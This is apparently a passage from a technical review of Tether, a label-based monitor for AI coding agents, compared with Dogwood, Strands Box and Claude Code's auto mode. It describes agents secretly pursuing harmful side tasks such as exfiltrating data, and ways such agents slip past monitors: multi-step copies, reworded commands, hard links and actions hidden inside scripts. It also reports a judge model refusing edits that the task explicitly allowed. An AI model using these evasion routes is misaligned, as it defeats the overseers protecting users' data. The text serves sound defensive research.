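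Refusing every database connection is safe but useless to an agent whose job is to update the database. Liang and colleagues suggest running an isolated copy of the server and redirecting the program to it. This would work for a small test database on the same computer, but not for a service that another organisation runs.

Some programs also exchange data through shared memory or other routes that bypass the ordinary system calls for reading and writing. Isolate cannot track this data, so Tether blocks these routes. The tracing program it uses, strace, also slowed the experiments, but Sistla and colleagues do not say by how much.

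### Files that act after a commit

While a command runs in the staging layer, programs outside the layer cannot see the files the command writes, so an editor extension doesn't run them and a synchronisation client doesn't upload them. This protects the computer during the run, but it also keeps deferred effects out of the record O(c,s).

For the complaints report, the record would contain one new file in a permitted folder. The policy layer would accept the file, `try` or Tether would move it to the real folder, and the client would upload it moments later, so staging would have delayed the upload without showing it in the record.

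A commit is still a good time to check for files that other programs execute. The upper folder contains the final version of every changed file, whether the agent's file tool, a script or a test run wrote it. Checking the folder against a list of protected paths can therefore catch writes that a check on the file tool would miss. This list is still a denylist, though, and could omit a path that needs protection.

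An operator could also stage the program that will read the file. With `try`, a build tool could run on top of the agent's uncommitted changes, and the policy layer could inspect the effects of the build before accepting those changes. This suits programs that an operator can start on demand. It would not help with the synchronisation client, because its main effect is the upload. A nightly clean-up job could run early in a staging layer, but the files may change before the scheduled run at two in the morning.

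## Following data across steps, and how well this works in tests

A staging layer records the effects of one command at a time, but whether an upload is acceptable can depend on what an earlier command put in the file. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent on a computer that holds a company's inventory. The user doesn't want the inventory to reach an outside code-hosting site, but the agent may send that site a harmless status report. The agent proposes three commands in turn:

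1. Upload the report.
2. Copy the inventory file over the report.
3. Upload the report.

The first and third commands have the same text, and a monitor would describe both as sending the same file to the same address. A policy layer that judges each command alone therefore has to allow both or refuse both. It could refuse the second command instead, but the user doesn't object to another copy of the inventory on the same computer. Searching the uploaded contents for inventory data would work here, but probably not if an earlier command had encrypted the file.

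### Labels that move with the data

Tether attaches a label to each file and updates the labels after every action. This technique, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. Tether's secrecy labels have four levels:

Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret

For two labels x and y, x ⊑ y means that x is no more secret than y, and x ⊔ y is the more secret of the two. The state that Tether keeps has three parts:

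S = ⟨ctx, priv, σ⟩

Here ctx is the label of the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far. The agent's privilege level, priv, is either User or Admin. The function σ gives the label of each resource r, which may be a file or a network address. Three rules cover the most common changes.

| Action | Change to the state |
|---|---|
| The agent reads r | ctx becomes ctx ⊔ σ(r) |
| The agent writes to r | σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ ctx |
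| A command copies a to b | σ(b) becomes σ(a) |

Reading raises the label of the context because the model may later repeat anything it has read. Writing passes that label on to the file for the same reason. Copying leaves ctx alone, since the contents go from one file to the other without passing through the model. (The full copy rule also lets an operator set a minimum label for everything in a folder.)

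Tether allows the agent to upload a file a to an outside address only if

ctx ⊔ σ(a) ⊑ Public

unless the address is on an approved list. At the start of the example the inventory is Sensitive and everything else is Public.

| Step | ctx | σ(report) before | Decision | σ(report) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Public | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over it | Public | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
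| 3. Upload the report | Public | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

In step 3, Public ⊔ Sensitive is Sensitive, which is more secret than Public, so the condition fails. It would also fail if the agent had copied the inventory to a temporary file and then copied that file over the report, because each copy keeps the label of its source. If the agent copies a public template to a new file and uploads that, the new file is Public and the upload goes ahead.

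The user in the example also wants the agent to read the inventory for local checks, which is harder to reconcile with the condition. Once a check prints something from the inventory, ctx is Sensitive, and the agent can no longer upload even an untouched public report. This strictness guards against leaks, since the agent writes the upload command itself and could put what it has read into the address. But none of Tether's rules lowers ctx. Many information-flow systems allow a label to be lowered deliberately, which is called declassification. Sistla and colleagues left it out because their policy did not need it, and they expect it to be easy to add. An operator who wants both the checks and the uploads would need either declassification or a separate agent for each job.

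A second pair of labels, Trusted and Untrusted, tracks where data came from in the same way. If the agent reads a page from an untrusted site, its context becomes Untrusted, and the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested then forbids the agent from gaining administrator privileges or editing protected system files. This limits what the agent can do after reading untrusted text, though it doesn't prevent prompt injection.

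Labels are accurate only if their starting values are, and the operator sets those values with patterns that match paths and addresses. In the tested policy, anything that matches no pattern starts as Public and Trusted, so a file of passwords with an unusual name could leave the computer even if Tether followed it accurately. A stricter default would be safer but would refuse more actions.

An operator could also use labels for the complaints report in the synchronised folder. The policy layer could refuse to put Sensitive data in the folder but still let the agent save public notes there, instead of blocking every write. Tether's tested policy has a rule like this for writes, but the rule exempts the workspace and the policy has no matching secrecy rule for copies, so the operator would have to adapt the policy.

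### Event histories in Dogwood and Strands Box

A policy layer can also account for earlier steps by keeping a record of events and searching it before each decision. AWS released Dogwood, a language for such rules, in August 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood adds conditions on past events to Cedar, whose own policies give the same answer to the same request whatever came before. A condition can depend on whether something happened within a certain time, how often it happened, how many different values occurred, or what a running total has reached. Dogwood's interpreter evaluates each condition against the history and passes the result to Cedar in the request's context.

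Histories can express some rules that labels cannot. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved the sale of the same number of shares in the same company during the previous hour. Tether cannot count or add, and Sistla and colleagues list these features as future work.

Rules that depend on an agent's past actions are easy to get wrong when the agent makes several calls at once. Suppose an operator caps total transfers at $5,000 and the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule counts completed transfers, the total is zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. If it counts requested transfers, the third is refused. InfoQ notes that the two versions of the policy differ by one word. Cedar's solver can't check such rules because it can't analyse Dogwood's conditions on past events.

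A history also has limits in time. In AWS's service, a condition can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session, and the program that calls the service supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count, so a rate limit doesn't cover all of a caller's activity. The same applies to a rule about an earlier copy. The history would no longer contain the copy, although the file would still contain the inventory. (Tether's labels would need durable storage to survive the end of a session too.)

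Whether a Dogwood rule can stop the repeated upload depends on what the events record. If the agent has separate tools for copying and uploading files, each copy event names its source and destination, and the rule can refuse step 3. If the agent has only a shell, the event contains the text of a command, and a rule about past events has the same weakness as a command list. Sistla and colleagues show that the rule then has to match that text, and that a differently written command that makes the same copy gets past it.

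Strands Box, which AWS released in October 2026, gives Dogwood better events. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a developer preview of a sandbox for Macs with four checkpoints for an agent's actions: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, one for network traffic, and one for calls to MCP servers. All four write to one history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. The operator can also require tests to pass before the agent publishes code.

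The operating system controls files that the operator grants to the agent directly, so reads and writes to them never reach the policy engine or its history. An operator could easily overlook this modelling gap. If the customer data were among those files, the rule against later web requests would not apply. The operator can close the gap by leaving such files off the list of direct grants, so that the agent has to reach them through the interpreters. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who worked on both projects, also acknowledges that the interpreters add to the code that has to be correct, and that a bug in them could let an agent bypass the policy. Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be small enough to verify is harder to meet when the mechanism includes a shell and a Python interpreter.

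Sistla and colleagues wrote out the Strands Box rules for their example. Its shell records which files each command reads and writes, but no event connects the two, and an upload event does not name the file. A rule therefore has to treat "one command read y and wrote x" as a copy, much as Tether does for a process. One rule of this sort refuses step 3. If the inventory goes through a temporary file, a second rule has to join two copies, and a third copy needs a third rule. With m kinds of action that can copy data, covering every chain of up to k copies takes

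m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns, which is 120 for three kinds of action and four copies. A fifth copy would escape them all. The alternative is a single rule against uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory. It covers chains of any length, but it also refuses the upload of the public template.

A competing system's developers made this comparison by reasoning, without testing it. Their stated reasons for not running Strands Box on their benchmarks are that it doesn't support arbitrary Linux programs or general Python and that Dogwood can't express useful policies over shell commands. Their argument about chains of copies still seems sound, because it follows from keeping a list of events rather than labels. Dogwood may be the better choice for an agent that has a few well-described tools and an operator who mainly wants approvals and spending limits.

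### What Tether's proofs cover

The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested has 24 rules, and whoever writes such a policy could easily miss a case. They therefore wrote Tether's policies and state in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. For this policy they proved seven guarantees that hold for any sequence of allowed actions, however long. For example, Secret data never enters the agent's context, Sensitive data reaches only local addresses and the application's own services, and the agent cannot gain administrator privileges after reading Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data.

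The proof of the first guarantee works roughly as follows. Suppose ctx ⊑ Sensitive at the start and still holds after n actions. Only reading a resource and receiving network data change ctx, and the policy allows them only when the source's label is at most Sensitive. The new ctx is the more secret of the old ctx and the source's label, which are both at most Sensitive, so ctx ⊑ Sensitive after n + 1 actions as well. To show that no originally Secret data arrives under a lower label, one also has to show that copying passes labels on correctly.

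A language model writes the proofs, and Lean limits the risk of this by rejecting any proof that contains a mistake. If the model finds no proof, it looks for a sequence of actions that breaks the guarantee.

The guarantees apply to the abstract actions that Isolate, Tether's observing component, derives from system calls. If a command copies the inventory by a method that Isolate misses, σ(report) stays Public and Tether allows the upload. The theorem remains true because the sequence of actions it describes contains no copy. An early version of Isolate missed hard links, which give one file two names. The proofs could not have revealed this because they cover only the policy, not the translation from system calls to abstract actions. The proofs about ActGov's policies had the same limit. Sistla and colleagues call the translation a semantic contract and list Isolate among the components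 that must work correctly, along with the kernel, the tracing program, the proxy and Lean.

### Tests on two benchmarks

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration in 88 Linux containers, with four harmful side tasks. LinuxArena has ten imitation production environments, more than 340 main tasks and 81 harmful side tasks. The agent does only the main task in benign runs and also pursues a side task in adversarial runs.

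They rebuilt each environment and replayed the recorded commands one by one under Tether. They gave the same runs to an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. They tested auto mode once with its default rules and once after adding Tether's policy and each task's lists of permitted files and hosts to its instructions.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
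|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
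| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The results differed greatly between the two benchmarks, which the combined rows don't show. On MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether was far better than auto mode by both measures. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed two attacks and blocked only a third as many benign runs as Tether did. Many operators might accept that trade-off. Most of the adversarial runs came from MonitoringBenchHonest and most of the benign ones from LinuxArena, so the totals also depend on how many runs of each kind the researchers could use.

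By default, auto mode's false alarms were mainly refusals of file edits that the main task explicitly allowed. Adding the policy reduced them, but the judge then applied the list of permitted addresses inconsistently. With or without the policy, it missed attacks hidden inside scripts because the command line did not show what the scripts did, as expected from the earlier `python clean.py` example. The judge also sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

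Anthropic reports better results for auto mode from its own tests, which included a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure Anthropic tried. The two sets of findings don't contradict each other, because Anthropic compared the judge with people clicking through approval prompts, while Sistla and colleagues compared it with a monitor that observes system calls. A block also doesn't necessarily end the task in Claude Code. The agent can try another way, and the product returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

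Catching all 344 attacks is strong evidence about attacks like these. A monitor that missed 1 per cent of attacks would have only about a 3 per cent chance of such a result (0.99³⁴⁴ ≈ 0.03). But that calculation assumes independent runs, and the 199 runs from MonitoringBenchHonest share four side tasks. The recorded agents also could not react to Tether. A live agent might try a different route after a refusal, and only the ten-task test described earlier examined this.

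### The 74 false alarms

Most of Tether's false alarms came from the policy, not from mistakes about what a command did.

| Reason for the block | Benign runs |
|---|---|
| The agent edited a protected system file without being asked to | 50 |
| A command read a file labelled Secret or Sensitive | 17 |
| The agent contacted an outside address that the task did not declare | 7 |

The 17 reads are the disk searches described earlier, in which Tether overestimates what the agent has learned. Sistla and colleagues consider the other 57 blocks correct, because the main task did not ask for those edits or connections. On that view, the false-alarm rate is 17 in 1,590, or 1.1 per cent.

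Whether Tether should refuse an edit depends on what the user meant. Some of the 50 edits happened because the agent installed a package and the installer changed the computer's list of user accounts. A user whose task needs the package probably wants the installation to succeed and hasn't thought about the account list, so the task description leaves out an effect of something the user wanted. Tether correctly identified the effect, but refusing the edit left the task unfinished. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could ask the user in such cases instead, which seems the better choice.

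### Runs left out of the main result

The 344 out of 344 result covers only runs that Sistla and colleagues call in scope. Every action in such a run must happen in the foreground, leave a trace that Isolate can capture, and have a meaning that Tether can represent. This excludes runs that use background processes or databases, two of the hardest cases for a staging layer.

They also excluded runs that needed an outside service they could not imitate, and runs they could not replay to the end. The second group includes runs where the benchmark triggers the attack only after the agent has finished. Such attacks are deferred effects, so the main result gives little information about how well Tether handles them.

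Sistla and colleagues then examined the remaining runs that they could replay. Of these, 28.2 per cent on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent on LinuxArena required understanding the contents of a file, as in the semantic attacks described earlier. For such runs, they suggest pairing Tether with a language model that inspects the contents.

For the other runs, they added rules that forbid every background process and every database connection. They report that Tether can then intercept "another" 36.3 per cent of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5 per cent on LinuxArena. It isn't clear which runs these are percentages of, and the two possible readings differ considerably. The word "another" suggests all the remaining replayable runs, as for the first pair of figures. But the sentence begins with the runs that don't need content inspection, which suggests the percentages are of that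 smaller group.

| Share of the remaining replayable runs | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| Need content inspection | 28.2% | 22.1% |
| *If the later figures refer to all these runs:* | | |
| Intercepted | 36.3% | 71.5% |
| Neither | 35.5% | 6.4% |
| *If they refer only to runs that need no content inspection:* | | |
| Intercepted | 26.1% | 55.7% |
| Neither | 45.7% | 22.2% |

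On either reading, a substantial share of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs falls into neither group. The percentages are also reported without the number of runs they are based on, so they cannot be combined with the 344 and 1,590 to find what share of each whole benchmark Tether covers.

Interception here is also a weaker result than blocking an attack in the main test, because under the stricter policy Tether stops any run that uses a database, whether the agent is stealing records or doing its job. Sistla and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this policy. The rate could be high on LinuxArena, where the tasks involve production software with several services. The result does show that an operator can respond to an unobserved effect with a refusal or a question, which is safer than letting it pass.

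### A policy refined on the benchmark's own runs

Sistla and colleagues developed the tested policy using runs from the benchmarks, rather than writing it in advance. A language model proposed a version, and they tried it on those runs to find rules to improve and checked that the seven guarantees still held. They repeated this until the policy met the guarantees without blocking too many benign runs.

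This is a sensible way to write a policy, but it makes the results look better than they might on new tasks. The false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent partly reflects how long they refined the policy. SaSh had a similar problem, because its developers chose the bugs it looks for after studying the test scripts. A fairer test would refine the policy on some tasks and measure it on others, preferably in environments not used for refinement. The comparison with auto mode's default rules is somewhat uneven, because those rules had not been refined this way. The version of auto mode given the policy had refined rules, but they were refined for Tether.

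The 24 rules were the same for every task, but the labels and the lists of permitted files and hosts were not. Sistla and colleagues set these from the description of the main task, without using information about the side tasks. That keeps the test fair, but somebody has to prepare a configuration for each new task or kind of task. If an operator forgets to declare an address that the task needs, Tether blocks the run. Good policies can also be slow to develop. Sistla and colleagues mention that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

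### How many blocks would be correct in ordinary use

About 18 per cent of the in-scope runs were adversarial, and 344 of Tether's 418 blocks, or 82 per cent, were therefore correct. An operator would see a very different proportion, because harmful runs are presumably much rarer in ordinary work. If p is the share of runs that are adversarial, r the share of those that the monitor blocks, and f the share of benign runs it blocks, then

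share of blocks that are correct = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Nobody has published a reliable value of p for coding agents. Suppose it is one in 1,000 and the benchmark results carry over. In 100,000 runs, 100 would be adversarial and 99,900 benign.

| Monitor | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100 | About 4,700 | 2.1% |
| Auto mode, default | About 92 | About 9,700 | 0.9% |
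| Auto mode with the policy | About 89 | About 3,500 | 2.5% |

About 2 per cent of Tether's blocks would be correct, even though it missed no attacks. Auto mode with the policy does slightly better on this measure but lets about 11 attacks through. The share of correct blocks is therefore a poor basis for choosing between monitors when one missed attack can do great harm.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If one run in 100 were adversarial, about 18 per cent of Tether's blocks would be correct. If p stayed at one in 1,000 but only the 17 unintended reads counted as false alarms, the share would be about 9 per cent. With p at one in 1,000, even a monitor that caught every adversarial run could wrongly block only about one benign run in 1,000 if half its blocks were to be correct, whereas Tether wrongly blocks 47 in 1,000.
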